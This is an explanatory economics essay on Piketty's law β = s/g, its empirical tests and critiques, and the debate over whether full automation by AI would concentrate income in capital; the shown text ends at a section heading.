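# Piketty's second fundamental law, β = s/g, and the argument that AI will concentrate wealth

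## What the law β = s/g says and where it comes from

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a history of wealth and income in rich countries, the French economist Thomas Piketty argues that the ratio of a country's wealth to its yearly income approaches, in the long run, its saving rate divided by its growth rate. He calls this the second fundamental law of capitalism. It implies that a country that keeps saving while its growth slows will end up with a great deal of wealth relative to its income.

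Economists have argued over the law since the book appeared. In December 2025 the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that Piketty was wrong about the past, but that his wider model would describe an economy in which machines replace human labour. They do not use the formula β = s/g itself. Judging their claim takes some simple algebra.

### The quantities involved

Piketty uses "capital" and "wealth" interchangeably to mean everything that people, firms and governments own and could sell, minus what they owe. This includes land, houses, machines, patents and company shares, but not skills, because nobody can sell them outright. National income is what a country's residents earn in a year from work and property, net of the cost of replacing worn-out buildings and machines.

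Suppose a country has capital worth $600 billion and a net income of $100 billion a year. Its capital/income ratio, β, is 6, so the capital is worth six years of income. Economists often write this as 600%. If residents put $10 billion of their income into new capital, beyond replacing what wears out, the net saving rate s is 10%. The growth rate g is the yearly growth of total real income, so it includes population growth as well as growth in output per person. The return on capital r is what a unit of capital earns in a year as rent, profit, interest or dividends. If the $600 billion earns $30 billion, r is 5%. The capital share α is the part of national income that goes to the owners of capital, here 30%, and the labour share is the other 70%.

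None of these numbers measures wealth concentration, which is how unequally people own the capital. β would be 6 whether one family owned all $600 billion or every household owned an equal share.

### Deriving the law

In his Berkeley lecture *What is Capital?*, the economist Gabriel Zucman derives the law from the single assumption that next year's wealth W is this year's wealth plus this year's saving.

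W(t+1) = W(t) + sY(t)

Here Y is national income, which grows to (1 + g)Y(t) by the following year. Dividing both sides by next year's income turns the equation into one about the ratio:

β(t+1) = (β(t) + s) / (1 + g)

Saving raises the ratio and income growth lowers it. In the long run the two effects balance, so β(t+1) = β(t). Then β(1 + g) = β + s, which simplifies to βg = s, or β = s/g.

If capital is five times income (β = 5) and the country saves 10% of its income, the new saving adds 2% to the capital stock each year. If income also grows at 2%, β stays at 5. If β were lower, the same saving would add more than 2% to the stock, and capital would grow faster than income until β returned to 5.

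*Capital is Back* (Piketty and Zucman, 2013), which supplied much of the book's data, illustrates the formula with a saving rate of 10%. β settles at about 3.3 when growth is 3% and at about 6.7 when growth is 1.5%. Halving the growth rate doubles the ratio even though the saving rate stays the same.

β approaches s/g very slowly, however. Subtracting s/g from both sides of the yearly equation shows that the distance between β and its final value shrinks by a factor of 1 + g each year, whatever the saving rate. At 1.5% growth, half the gap closes in about 47 years. In a country whose growth dropped from 3% to 1.5%, β would climb from 3.3 to 5.0 in the first 47 years and reach only 5.8 after 93. At 0.5% growth, closing half the gap takes 139 years. This makes the law awkward for forecasting, because slower growth makes the final ratio both higher and further off. At zero growth there is no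 final ratio, and β rises by s every year for as long as people keep saving.

The derivation requires both s and g to hold steady, or at least average out, over that long run. It also requires that asset prices not diverge permanently from other prices, because the starting equation has no term for capital gains. Piketty and Zucman give an extreme example where the price condition fails, in which the only capital is a fixed amount of land. Nobody can add to the land by saving, so s is zero and the formula puts β at zero. But the price of land rises as incomes grow, so β stays positive.

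The derivation doesn't depend on why people save. Zucman notes that the result is the same whether they are preparing for retirement or planning to leave money to their children. This makes the formula very general, but it also explains little, because it is close to pure accounting as long as s and g are constant. The prediction people care about, that slower growth brings a higher β, also requires that s not fall along with g. Krusell and Smith (2014), in *Is Piketty's "Second Law of Capitalism" Fundamental?*, dispute this assumption for the net saving rate.

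### Two readings of one equation

Roy Harrod derived the formula in 1939 and Evsey Domar in 1947, long before Piketty's book, but they used it to explain growth rather than β. They assumed that technology determines how much capital it takes to produce a given output. If each dollar of yearly income always requires five dollars of capital, β is fixed at 5. The equation becomes g = s/β, and the saving rate determines growth. A country that saves 10% of its income grows at 2%, and one that saves 15% grows at 3%.

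But the labour force and its productivity have their own growth rate, and nothing in this setup makes it match the rate at which saving adds machines, so balanced growth would be a coincidence. Machines stand idle if saving adds them faster than the supply of workers grows, and workers are left without jobs if it adds them more slowly.

Robert Solow's 1956 model removed the problem by letting firms substitute capital for labour. A firm with more capital per worker can still use it, though each addition raises output by less than the one before. Long-run growth now comes from outside the model, from population and productivity, and β adjusts. If a country growing at 2% raises its saving rate from 10% to 15%, income grows faster for a while as capital accumulates. Diminishing returns then bring growth back to 2%, leaving the country richer than it would have been, with a β of 7.5 instead of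 5.

Piketty's law is the Solow reading. The same three letters therefore support two quite different stories about what more saving does, and which story is right depends on whether capital runs into diminishing returns for want of labour. (In an AK economy, where output is proportional to capital alone, it never does.)

### From the amount of capital to its share of income

Piketty's first fundamental law is α = r × β. It is an accounting identity, true in every year and every country, because it only restates the definitions: capital worth six years of income that earns 5% a year brings in 30% of income. Putting the long-run value of β into it gives

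α = r × s/g

With r at 5% and s at 10%, the capital share is about 17% when growth is 3% and about 33% when growth is 1.5%. This relationship is central to what Piketty expects for the twenty-first century. Population growth is slowing in most places and productivity growth may slow too, so if people keep saving at the same rate, owners of capital will receive a larger share of output.

The arithmetic holds r fixed, which cannot be right in general, since at 0.5% growth the same numbers would put capital's share of national income at 100%. The return on capital normally falls as capital becomes more plentiful. How far it falls depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily capital replaces labour in production. If σ is exactly 1, the return falls in proportion to the rise in β and the capital share doesn't change. As capital accumulates, its share falls if σ is below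 1 and rises if σ is above 1.

Piketty and Zucman think σ is now probably above 1, because a modern economy has so many uses for capital. In their example σ is 1.5, and doubling β from 2.5 to 5 raises the capital share from 28% to 36% while the return falls from about 11% to 7%. They find that capital shares in rich countries rose from 15–25% in the 1970s to 25–35% in 2010 while returns declined somewhat, which is consistent with σ above 1. But they call this part of their work exploratory, and they grant that greater bargaining power for capital owners could have produced the same pattern.

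In their view, a higher β also matters for inequality among people because wealth ownership is always very concentrated. This concentration is an additional premise that doesn't follow from the formula. Piketty's better-known argument that inequality grows when r exceeds g doesn't follow from the formula either.

### Does the formula fit the record?

Piketty and Zucman assembled national balance sheets for the United States, Japan, Germany, France, Britain, Italy, Canada and Australia. These list what households and governments own and owe at market prices. Private wealth in these countries rose from 200–300% of national income in 1970 to 400–600% in 2010. National wealth, which also includes what governments own minus what they owe, rose a little less steeply, from 250–400% to 400–650%.

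The table compares six of the countries with the formula. Growth and saving are averages for 1970–2010 from Piketty and Zucman, and the s/g column is saving divided by growth.

| Country | Growth g | Net private saving s | s/g | Private wealth/income, 1970 | Private wealth/income, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.9% | 15.0% | 7.9 | under 2.5 | over 6.5 |
| Germany | 2.0% | 12.2% | 6.1 | 2 | just over 4 |
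| Japan | 2.5% | 14.6% | 5.8 | under 3 | about 6 |
| France | 2.2% | 11.1% | 5.0 | about 3 | about 5.5 |
| Britain | 2.2% | 7.3% | 3.3 | about 3 | about 5.5 |
| United States | 2.8% | 7.7% | 2.8 | just over 3 | about 4 |

The formula fits some countries. Italy and Japan saved a lot, grew slowly and accumulated the most wealth relative to income, while the United States saved less, grew faster and has the lowest ratio in the table. Britain is the obvious exception. Its saving and growth would barely have moved the ratio from its 1970 level, but private wealth nearly doubled relative to income.

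Asset prices explain most of that. Piketty and Zucman split the growth of national wealth into a part due to saving and a remainder that they attribute to capital gains, meaning that asset prices rose faster than consumer prices. Over the forty years, capital gains account for 58% of the growth in wealth in Britain and 28% in the United States, while Germany had capital losses. On average across the eight countries, about 60% of the rise in the national wealth/income ratio came from saving, with research spending counted as saving, and about 40% came from capital gains. Because capital gains are calculated as a remainder, they also include any error in measuring saving.

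So the condition about prices failed over four decades. Piketty and Zucman reply that the gains were mostly a recovery from earlier losses. In their longer series, which covers four countries from 1870, British assets lost 1.9% a year in relative value between 1910 and 1950, then gained 0.9% a year until 1980 and 2.4% a year until 2010. Over the full 140 years, saving accounts for 89% of the growth of wealth in Britain, 91% in France and 76% in the United States.

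This is decent evidence that changes in relative prices cancel out over long periods, at least in Britain and France. It is weaker evidence for the law as a forecast, because the decomposition uses the actual saving and growth rates from each period. It would fit equally well if people saved less whenever growth slowed. Piketty and Zucman's only evidence on whether they do is a comparison across their eight countries, where national saving rates show no relationship to growth rates.

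Madsen, Minniti and Venturini (2018), in *Assessing Piketty's Second Law of Capitalism*, tested the formula more directly. They regressed the logarithm of β on the logarithm of s/g, using yearly data for 1870–2010. If the law holds exactly, the coefficient is 1, meaning that β doubles when s/g doubles. They ran the test first on Piketty and Zucman's four long series, then on their own data for 21 OECD countries. For the second test, they counted only equipment and non-residential buildings as capital, used gross saving, and added depreciation δ to the growth rate. They also included past values of the variables in the regression to estimate the long-run effect as well as the response within a year.

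The coefficients were between 0.10 and 0.19, or between 0.04 and 0.08 with controls for shocks and trends that countries share. Most of the estimates are statistically distinguishable from zero, so β does move with s/g, but a doubling of s/g is associated with a β at most 14% higher.

Some of this shortfall may come from the method. The yearly s/g swings widely because growth can fall to zero or below in a recession, while β takes decades to respond. The regressions also include a separate time trend for each country, which could absorb the slow drift that the law describes. The estimate of 0.1 therefore shouldn't be taken as the true long-run effect. Still, the gap between 0.1 and 1 is large, and it appears in two data sets that measure capital in quite different ways.

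Madsen and colleagues estimated the effects of saving and growth separately. In the 21-country data, the coefficient is −0.10 for growth and a statistically insignificant 0.02 for saving. The negative effect of growth fits Piketty's argument that slowing growth raises the capital-income ratio, but it is much smaller than the formula predicts. With their depreciation rate of 8%, a fall in growth from 3% to 1.5% lowers g + δ from 11% to 9.5%, which should raise the ratio by 16% if gross saving holds steady. Their estimate implies a rise of about 1.5%. For the years after 1945, the effect of growth on total capital is no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to equipment and buildings moving in opposite directions. Faster growth went with more equipment relative to income and, at least after 1970, slightly less capital in buildings.

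## Objections to the law: saving, falling returns and house prices

Piketty's forecast relies on the formula and three further assumptions: that saving holds up as growth slows, that the return on capital holds up as capital accumulates, and that ownership stays concentrated. His critics dispute all three, and he has partly accepted their criticism of some.

### Would people keep saving?

The law assumes a fixed net saving rate, which requires a country to save much more of its gross income when growth is slow. Net saving is what remains after replacing worn-out capital, and under the law slow growth leads to a very large capital stock relative to income, so there is more to replace. Suppose net saving is 10% of net income and capital loses 5% of its value each year. At 3% growth, β is 3.3 and the country has to save 23% of its gross income, replacement included. At 0.5% growth, β is 20,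 replacing worn-out capital costs as much as the whole of net income, and the gross saving rate is 55%.

Krusell and Smith show that with a constant net saving rate s, the gross saving rate is s(g + δ)/(g + sδ), where δ is the depreciation rate. This approaches 100% as growth approaches zero, however small s is. They know of no standard theory in which people save like that.

The textbook version of Solow's model holds the gross saving rate fixed instead. In Krusell and Smith's example, with gross saving of 26% and depreciation of 5%, halving growth from 3% to 1.5% raises β from 3.88 to 5. The law with s held fixed predicts that β would double. The table extends their example to slower growth.

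| Growth | β with gross saving fixed at 26% | Net saving rate this implies | β with net saving fixed at 11.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.9 | 11.6% | 3.9 |
| 1.5% | 5.0 | 7.5% | 7.8 |
| 0.5% | 6.2 | 3.1% | 23 |
| 0% | 7.0 | 0% | no limit |

β still equals s/g in the second column wherever growth is positive (7.5% divided by 1.5% is 5). The formula survives, but s falls along with g, so most of the predicted rise in β disappears.

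The usual theory of household saving also predicts zero net saving in an economy without growth. If a family earns a steady wage and a steady return on its wealth, and wants to keep its consumption steady, it spends all of its wage and return, so its wealth stays the same.

Krusell and Smith also find that the American net national saving rate has drifted down towards zero since 1950. It went negative in the recession that began in 2007, and averaged about zero over roughly the five years before they wrote in 2014. Across the six decades, both gross and net saving were higher when growth was higher, and the fitted line puts net saving slightly below zero at zero growth. This is awkward for Piketty, though the evidence is only six data points from one country, and national saving includes government deficits. Comparing countries isn't much better evidence. Krusell and Smith see no systematic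 relationship between saving and growth in Piketty and Zucman's figures, but they point out that countries differ in their attitudes to saving and the institutions that affect it, and that a proper test would follow a set of countries over time.

In June 2014, the economist Brad DeLong complained in Equitable Growth's *Department of “Huh?!”* that an early draft of their paper put the depreciation rate, δ, at 10%. If capital is worth four to six years of output and a tenth of it wears out each year, depreciation would equal 40–60% of GDP. The actual figure is about 15%. DeLong also noted that Piketty's book gives the gross-saving version of the law, s/(g + δ), in a note.

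James Hamilton, an economist who had independently made the same criticism of Piketty, replied in Econbrowser's *Educating Brad DeLong* that any positive depreciation rate leads to the same absurdity at zero growth. He didn't think the note helped, because the gross and net saving rates can't both stay constant when growth changes. If neither stays constant, β = s/g only defines s and predicts nothing.

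Hamilton is right about the limit, but DeLong's complaint matters at the growth rate of about 1.5% that Piketty projects for the second half of this century. With gross saving at 26%, halving growth from 3% to 1.5% raises β by 17% if depreciation is 10%, by 29% if it is 5%, and by 50% if it is 2%. These increases are all much smaller than the doubling that the law implies.

### Does more capital earn more income?

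A higher β raises the capital share only if the return on capital doesn't fall too fast. Solow (2015) called the speed of that fall a fundamental question in medium-run macroeconomics. The answer depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution.

Economists often assume that σ is constant and that capital earns what its last unit adds to output. The return is then r = aβ^(−1/σ), where a is a constant that reflects technology. Multiplying by β gives the capital share:

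α = aβ^((σ−1)/σ)

In a country where β is 6, r is 5% and α is 30%, the effect of doubling β to 12 depends on σ. If σ is 1.5, the return falls to 3.1% and the capital share rises to about 38%. If σ is 0.5, the return falls to 1.25% and the capital share halves to 15%.

Piketty puts σ between 1.3 and 1.6. Most other estimates are far lower. In *A note on Piketty and diminishing returns to capital* (2014), Rognlie found a median of 0.52 across 31 sources from an earlier survey, with 26 below 1. Havranek, Gechert and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies for *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (2022). The average was 0.9, which fell to 0.3 once they corrected for publication bias and two problems of method.

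The disagreement is larger than these numbers suggest, because the published estimates are of the gross elasticity and Piketty needs a net one. A machine that earns 10% a year before depreciation and loses 5% of its value has a net return of 5%. If accumulation pushes the gross return down to 9%, a drop of a tenth, the net return falls to 4%, a drop of a fifth. Depreciation doesn't shrink when returns do, so diminishing returns always reduce net income proportionally more. Using American figures, Rognlie calculates that the net elasticity is about two-thirds of the gross one. A net σ of 1.5 therefore requires a gross σ of about 2.3, and 30 of his 31 sources are below 2. Even with a gross σ of 1, doubling β would halve capital's share of net income.

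Rognlie allows that the studies may miss substitution that takes decades. Firms can't redesign a factory in the year wages rise, and Piketty's argument is about the very long run. Karabarbounis and Neiman, an exception to the low estimates, tried to capture longer-run behaviour by comparing trends in the price of capital goods across countries. They estimated a gross σ of 1.25. At Rognlie's conversion rate, that is a net σ of about 0.8, which is still too low for Piketty's argument.

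Piketty inferred his higher figure from the way α and β fell together in the first half of the twentieth century and rose together at the end of it. If the rise in β caused the rise in α, σ must be above 1. Raval (2019), in *What's Wrong with Capital in the Twenty-First Century's Model?*, objects that technology was changing too. Any value of σ can fit the record, given a suitable history of technical change favouring capital or labour. Raval runs his own regressions on American manufacturing from 1970 to 2010, using factor prices and costs. When he assumes that technical change favoured neither capital nor labour, he gets a σ of 1.9. When he allows it to favour one of them at a steady rate, the estimate drops to 0.56, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 1.07. These data alone therefore can't rule out a gross σ of 1, but they don't support a value of 2.

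### House prices

Inferring σ from the joint rise of α and β has a more basic problem. Piketty measures capital at market value, but the formula for α refers to the quantity of capital that firms and households use. If land becomes scarcer, rents rise, and so does the price of land, because buyers are paying for those rents. Capital income and the value of capital then both rise relative to national income, whatever σ is, even if nobody has accumulated more capital.

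This seems to be much of what happened. Across the eight countries in Piketty and Zucman's data, national wealth rose by an average of 223 percentage points of national income between 1970 and 2010. In a 2014 note, Rognlie calculated that the rise would have been only 35 points without capital gains. That implies saving contributed much less than the 60% in Piketty and Zucman's breakdown, though their breakdown counts research spending as saving and his figure does not. Rognlie also found that if companies are valued at the recorded cost of their assets, which should avoid the problem of unrecorded research, the ratio of wealth to income would have fallen without capital gains.

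Housing accounts for about 80% of the rise in the domestic capital/income ratio over the same forty years. It also accounts for the whole long-run increase in the net capital share of income in the G7 countries, which Rognlie (2015) traced from 1948 to 2010 in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*. Housing's contribution grew from roughly 3 percentage points of private-sector income to nearly 10. The contribution of everything else fell until the 1970s and then partly recovered, ending below its 1950s level.

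Much of that income is rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves, which national accountants include to treat owned and rented homes alike. It goes to a much broader group than company profits do. People also tend to spend a larger share of their budgets on housing when it gets more expensive, which suggests that the elasticity of substitution between housing and other goods is low and that scarcity pushes up capital's share. Rognlie therefore proposes relaxing the land-use rules that keep housing scarce.

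Outside housing, he found that the capital share in American corporations mostly didn't move with the value of capital from 1948 to 2013. If the required return is held constant, the share's fall and recovery come almost entirely from a residual that he interprets as profit above the cost of capital, such as firms earn when they can charge more than their costs. Although a residual is weak evidence for market power in particular, it is decent evidence against the idea that companies earned more because they had accumulated more equipment and buildings.

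Piketty (2015), in *About Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, concedes much of this. He grants that a model with a single good needs σ above 1 to explain why α and β rose together, but says this is "not my favored interpretation". He prefers an account with several sectors, in which the relative prices of assets move a lot and bargaining power shifts between owners and workers, or between landlords and tenants. He adds that substitution can be easier between sectors than within any one of them. He says robots and high substitutability may be important in the future, but that for now the important capital-intensive sectors are traditional ones such as real estate and energy.

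Rognlie's figures from about the same time support him on that. Computers, communications equipment, software and household electronics were worth about 15% of American GDP, while buildings were worth 175%.

Piketty's preferred account, that housing policy and bargaining power raised the capital share, fits the record better than a high σ does. But if that account is right, slower growth need not raise the share further, so it no longer gives a forecast. The low estimates of σ all come from economies in which production needed human workers, and they may not apply if it stops needing them.

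### Who owns the capital?

Piketty explains the concentration of wealth, which β doesn't measure, with a separate argument about the gap between the return on capital and the growth rate, r − g.

Piketty argues that a large r − g amplifies inequality that has other causes. He does not claim, as people often think, that r > g makes inequality grow without end. If r is 5% and g is 1%, a family that reinvests a fifth of its capital income keeps pace with the economy and can spend the rest. This would be true even if every family owned the same amount, so inequality has to come from something else. The causes he lists are differences in number of heirs, investment results, wages and taste for saving. If r − g is one percentage point higher, a fortune that nobody draws on becomes about a third larger relative to the economy over a thirty-year generation. The effects of past luck therefore last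 longer, and new earnings take longer to catch up.

In models of this kind, the top of the wealth distribution settles into a Pareto distribution. Its inverted Pareto coefficient is the average wealth of everyone above some high threshold, divided by the threshold. At a coefficient of 2, people with more than $10 million have $20 million on average. In Piketty's simulation, raising r − g from 2% to 3% raises the coefficient from 2.28 to 3.25. He equates this with the top 1%'s share of all wealth rising from 20–30%, as in Europe or the United States today, to 50–60%, as in Europe before the First World War.

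Jones (2014), in *Pareto and Piketty*, derives a similar result from a very simple model in which people live off their wealth, die at random and leave equal inheritances to all newborns. Inequality at the top is then

(r − g − wealth tax rate − share of wealth consumed each year) / (population growth + death rate)

The formula supports Piketty's mechanism but also shows how easily changes in spending or taxes could offset it. If the rich spend an extra 1% of their wealth each year, or a government taxes that wealth at 1%, a one-point rise in r − g has no effect. Jones also warns that r and g depend on each other, and considers it unclear whether r − g is the fundamental force behind wealth inequality.

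That dependence is a problem for Piketty's forecast because the law conflicts with the r − g argument. Under the law, the capital share rises as capital becomes abundant, but abundant capital earns a lower return. Rognlie starts from r = 5% and g = 3% and lets growth fall while holding net saving fixed. He finds that r − g shrinks unless the gross σ is around 4 or higher, which is above every estimate in his survey. The gap can widen if saving falls along with growth, but then β hardly rises, so there is little to push up the capital share.

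Krusell and Smith's simulation has the same feature. Their households differ in patience and save partly to insure against losing their jobs. Lowering growth from 0.7% a quarter to zero raises β from 3.5 to 4.6, but the top 1%'s share of wealth stays at about 21%. Overall inequality falls slightly, because poorer households save more and fewer of them are in debt. This is a counterexample to the idea that a higher β must come with more concentrated wealth. It doesn't test the amplifier, though, because r falls almost exactly as much as g in their model, and r − g never widens.

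In a later reply, *Capital, Predistribution and Redistribution* (2016), Piketty calls the effect of slower growth on r − g "fundamentally ambiguous". He still thinks the gap is likely to be larger in slow-growing societies, partly because owners there can earn a return with less work.

Góes (2025), in *Testing Piketty's Hypothesis on the Drivers of Income Inequality*, looked for the effect in yearly data from 18 advanced economies between 1980 and 2012. He estimated a separate model for each country and traced the effects of an unexpected one-point rise in r − g. The top 1%'s share of income fell in at least three-quarters of the countries. So did the saving rate, as Krusell and Smith would expect. The typical effect on the capital share soon faded to about zero.

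Góes measures r by the after-tax yield on government bonds. Piketty objected to an earlier version of the paper on the grounds that the very rich earn higher returns. Góes answers that the difference in level doesn't matter if the two returns move together, and shows that they do in American data. When he calculates r from the national accounts instead, the effect on top incomes is close to zero.

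The bigger difficulty is that he measures shares of income, while r − g amplifies inequality of wealth and takes generations to do so. In yearly data, r − g often jumps because a recession has cut g, and recessions also reduce profits and bonuses at the top. Piketty attributes most of the rise in top American incomes since 1980 to pay, which he says has little to do with r − g. The study is therefore good evidence that r − g doesn't explain recent changes in income inequality, but much weaker evidence about fortunes over a century.

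Over that longer span the evidence is mostly historical. In France and Britain the richest 1% owned 60% or more of all wealth around 1910, after a long period in which returns far exceeded growth. They now own 25–30%. The fall came with two world wars, a depression, fast postwar growth and progressive taxation. With so many changes at once, nobody has cleanly isolated the effect of r − g.

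## How full automation changes the law and capital's share of income

If AI makes the economy grow faster and people save the same fraction of their income, β = s/g falls. A country that saves 10% of its income and goes from 2% growth to 10% would see β drop from 5 to 1. If the return on capital stayed at 5%, capital's share of income would drop from 25% to 5%. So if anything, the law alone suggests that AI would make capital less important.

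Trammell and Patel's argument in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) is about substitution between capital and labour, and never uses the formula. They think capital and labour have historically been gross complements, with σ below 1. Extra hammers are worth little without workers to use them, so accumulation lowered the return on capital and raised wages, which limited capital's share. They compare owners of capital to people who own the oases in a desert. If the owners all dig new oases until water is plentiful, the price of water falls proportionally more than the quantity rises, and they earn less than before. Advanced AI and robotics would raise σ above 1. Robots that need no workers would stay useful as their numbers grew, so their owners' share of income would rise towards 100%.

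Trammell and Patel call the end state full automation. In a note added in January 2026, they define it as a situation in which capital is abundant and machines could make every good and service, or a close substitute. People might still work, and even earn high wages, but production wouldn't depend on them.

### An economy that runs on capital alone

The simplest version is the AK economy, where each unit of capital produces A units of output a year, however much capital there is. After depreciation, national income is (A − δ)K. Dividing capital by income gives

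β = 1/(A − δ)

People save a fraction s of that income, which adds s(A − δ)K to the capital stock each year. Capital therefore grows at the rate

g = s(A − δ)

Income is proportional to capital, so it grows at the same rate. Dividing s by g gives 1/(A − δ) again, so β = s/g still holds. Madsen and colleagues, who derive this, point out that a rise in saving now raises growth permanently, unlike in Solow's model.

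Suppose A − δ is 25%. Then β is 4 whether people save 20% or 40% of their income, but growth is 5% in the first case and 10% in the second. This is how Harrod and Domar read the equation, but their problem of idle machines doesn't arise here because the machines don't need workers.

The return on capital, r, equals A − δ, so the first law gives α = r × β = 1. Capital receives all income whatever the value of β, and would do so even if A − δ were 100% and β were only 1. Private wealth in the United States was worth about four years of income in 2010, so in principle capital's share could rise from a minority of income to all of it with no change in β.

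Since g = s × r, the return also exceeds growth whenever people save less than their whole income. In the example, r is 25% and growth is 5% or 10%. Rognlie's finding that a rising β tends to close the gap between r and g doesn't apply here, because accumulating capital no longer lowers r.

The growth equation also gives Trammell and Patel a reason to think today's economies don't work this way. If g were s(A − δ), every invention that raised A would permanently raise the growth rate. But growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries, which makes more sense if labour has been the bottleneck.

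### When households choose how much to save

Krusell and Smith's objection to a constant net saving rate has much less force in an AK economy. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, let households choose the saving that makes them best off over time. The households discount the future at a yearly rate ρ, and a number η measures how much they dislike uneven consumption. Once machines can do every task, growth settles at

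g = (A − δ − ρ)/η

With A at 30%, δ at 5%, ρ at 3% and η at 2, the economy grows at 11% a year. Households save 44% of their net income, and β is 4, as before. They keep saving because the return on capital never falls so low that delaying consumption stops being worthwhile. This requires A to exceed δ + ρ.

Krusell and Smith mention growth driven by capital alone in a footnote, but leave it out of their analysis because empirical research had rejected it in favour of human capital and technology as the sources of long-run growth. This is a good reason to ignore the case when studying the twentieth century, but a weak one when studying an economy in which machines have replaced human skills.

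Korinek and Suh also show how an economy might get there. They divide all work into small, complementary tasks, and machines can do those below a level of complexity that rises over time. As long as enough tasks still require people, labour is scarce and earns more than capital. Once machines can do a large enough share of tasks, some people have to compete with them, and a unit of labour earns only what a unit of capital earns. With ten times as much capital as labour, this happens when machines can do 10/11 of all tasks, or about 91%. Labour's share of income is then 1/11, and it approaches zero as capital accumulates. In one of their examples, wages grow until machines can do roughly 83% of tasks and then fall by about 85%.

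The tasks themselves remain strong complements throughout, and capital and labour become perfect substitutes only because machines can do nearly all of the tasks. The low historical estimates of σ are weak evidence against Trammell and Patel, since σ in this model stays low until labour loses its advantage. But the collapse isn't inevitable. If human work has no upper limit of complexity and enough hard tasks remain, wages in the model can rise forever.

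### How much substitution is enough

An economy can also have σ above 1 and never approach a capital share of 100%. Suppose the workforce and technology stay fixed while capital accumulates. With a constant σ above 1, output per unit of capital falls, but never below a floor of

a^(σ/(σ−1))

Here a is the weight of capital in production, and the overall scale of productivity is 1. The floor is what a unit of capital would produce with no workers at all. Capital grows without limit only if saving out of that output more than replaces what wears out:

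gross saving rate × floor > δ

The table uses a = 0.4 and a gross saving rate of 26%. The capital shares are shares of income before depreciation.

| σ | Floor | Saving rate × floor | Result if δ is 5% | Result if δ is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.4% | 1.7% | Capital stops growing, with a share of 69% | Capital stops growing, with a share of 38% |
| 3 | 25.3% | 6.6% | Capital grows without limit, and its share approaches 100% | Capital stops growing, with a share of 36% |

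The numbers depend on the assumed scale of productivity, which matters as much as σ does. If everything became a little more than three times as productive, a σ of 1.5 would be enough at 5% depreciation. With a fivefold increase, a σ of 3 would be enough at 30% depreciation.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht argues that Trammell and Patel skip the cases in which capital stops growing. He describes three scenarios. In the first, the historical one, capital and labour are complements and the capital share stays around 30–40%. In the second, substitution is easy and the share rises to perhaps 50%, 60% or 70%, but the return on capital eventually falls too low for further accumulation. Labour's share goes to zero only in the third, where the return stays high enough forever for accumulation to continue. Albrecht reports that the AI policy researcher Séb Krier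 also considers the third scenario a knife-edge case.

"Knife-edge" seems too strong, because the condition is an inequality that a range of values can satisfy. The difference between the last two scenarios also matters less than it appears to. If workers in the σ = 3 economy became 2% more productive every year, capital couldn't outgrow effective labour and its share would stop rising, but only at about 96%. Still, Albrecht is right that a σ above 1 isn't enough by itself.

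He adds that rapid progress makes substitution easy but also quickly makes machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers require a 3% annual return after depreciation, capital has to earn 33% a year before depreciation. Trammell and Patel cite the same 30% for GPUs, the chips that run most AI, compared with a traditional rule of thumb of 5–10% for capital in general.

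But obsolescence differs from wear, because a chip that loses value when a better one comes out can still do as much computing as before. The same saving also now buys more computing. In calculating his 33% hurdle, Albrecht raises depreciation without also raising the productivity of new machines, although he says elsewhere that cheaper robots would work in the other direction.

His point that the return has to stay high forever is harder to answer, because land, energy or materials could run short. In an extension of Korinek and Suh's model, such a scarce resource eventually stops growth, and wages still collapse. Scarcity wouldn't necessarily raise labour's share, because Piketty counts land as capital, so the income from scarce land would also go to owners of capital.

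### Services that people want from people

Even if machines could make everything, labour might keep a large share of income because customers want some services from a person. The economist Alex Imas calls these services the relational sector in *What will be scarce?* (2026), and includes teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality. He compares automation to the change in farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. Food became cheap, but people could eat only so much, so they spent the rest of their money elsewhere. He expects spending to shift from automated goods to human services in the same way. Labour's share may fall, he says, but "it will not shrink to zero".

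Imas points out that rich households already spend disproportionately on eating out, entertainment and education. He also ran an experiment in which people bid for art prints. When a print was the only copy, its value rose by 44% if a human had made it and by 21% if AI had. This is evidence that people will pay for human origin, but the experiment didn't measure how much of their budgets they would spend on it.

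Trammell agrees that human services could keep the labour share high. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he gives an example in which people get the following satisfaction from K units of machine-made goods and L units of human services:

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction as human services, and people could live without the services entirely. Prices are proportional to the satisfaction one more unit brings. If L stays at 1, labour's share of spending is 9% when K is 1, 52% when K is 5, and 99% when K is 10, because people then have so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing to them.

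Trammell doesn't expect this, mainly because people keep inventing new goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their income on singers. But people invented cars and smartphones, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today, as other companies introduced new drinks. With advanced AI, machines could invent the new goods as well as make them. Trammell adds that human services take up the customer's time, so people may turn down even free ones if machines offer something better to do.

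In Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* (June 2026), Imas argues that performers are the wrong comparison. A doctor's paperwork could disappear while patients still pay for a person to deliver the diagnosis and support them. This is a good reply to the singer example, because care and education are much larger sectors than live music. But nobody knows how much people would pay to keep a human involved, and Imas says economists haven't collected the data.

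Both economists cite Joachim Hubmer's finding that richer American households spend relatively more on labour-intensive goods, which should raise labour's share of income as the country gets richer. Labour's share fell anyway, because technology made capital more useful. This supports Trammell's view that new uses for capital can outweigh the demand for human work, but the evidence covers only a few decades, when nearly all production still needed people.

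The evidence from computing is mixed. Patel mentions research by Chad Jones showing that computing's share of the economy has been falling even though the number of transistors has increased enormously. But Patel also says that renting an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, costs more than it did three years ago because better models have made computing more valuable.

Trammell still expects capital's share to rise. But he conceded in the discussion that fully automating some goods has an "ambiguous" effect on the overall capital share, because the value of those goods could fall faster than their quantity grows.

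### When machines get cheaper

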